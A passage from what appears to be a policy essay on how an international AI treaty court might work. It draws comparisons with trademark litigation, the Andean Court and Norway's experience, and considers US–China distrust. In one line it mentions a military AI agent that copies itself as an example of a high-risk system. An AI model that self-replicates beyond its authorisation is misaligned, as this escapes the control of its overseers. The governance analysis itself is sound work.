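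Trademark law also gives rivals a reason to take part in a case. The owner of the older yoghurt name will oppose the new one, so the court hears from people who want a broad reading of the law and people who want a narrow one. A treaty could similarly let a developer challenge a competitor's licence if the developer has redesigned its own product to comply with a ban and the competitor has not. Some developers would abuse this right to delay better products, so a judge should be able to dismiss weak challenges quickly.

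Many of the likely parties have courts that can rule against their own governments, but Chinese courts would struggle to do so in a sensitive case. They might still refer disputes about chatbots or workplace cameras, as Andean courts referred disputes about trademarks. But judges under pressure from a defence ministry, in any country, seem much less likely to refer a question about a military agent that copies itself.

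The United States and China also have little trust in each other. Norway had a treaty it wanted to keep, a market its companies depended on and twenty years of mostly low-stakes cases to get used to an outside court. An AI treaty could try to create a similar history by starting the court with consumer and workplace bans, then adding the most dangerous systems once judges had seen how it works. But for years, no common court would interpret the bans on those systems. The gradual approach might also fail, since the Andean Court has answered thousands of questions about trademarks and patents without becoming nearly as influential in other areas.
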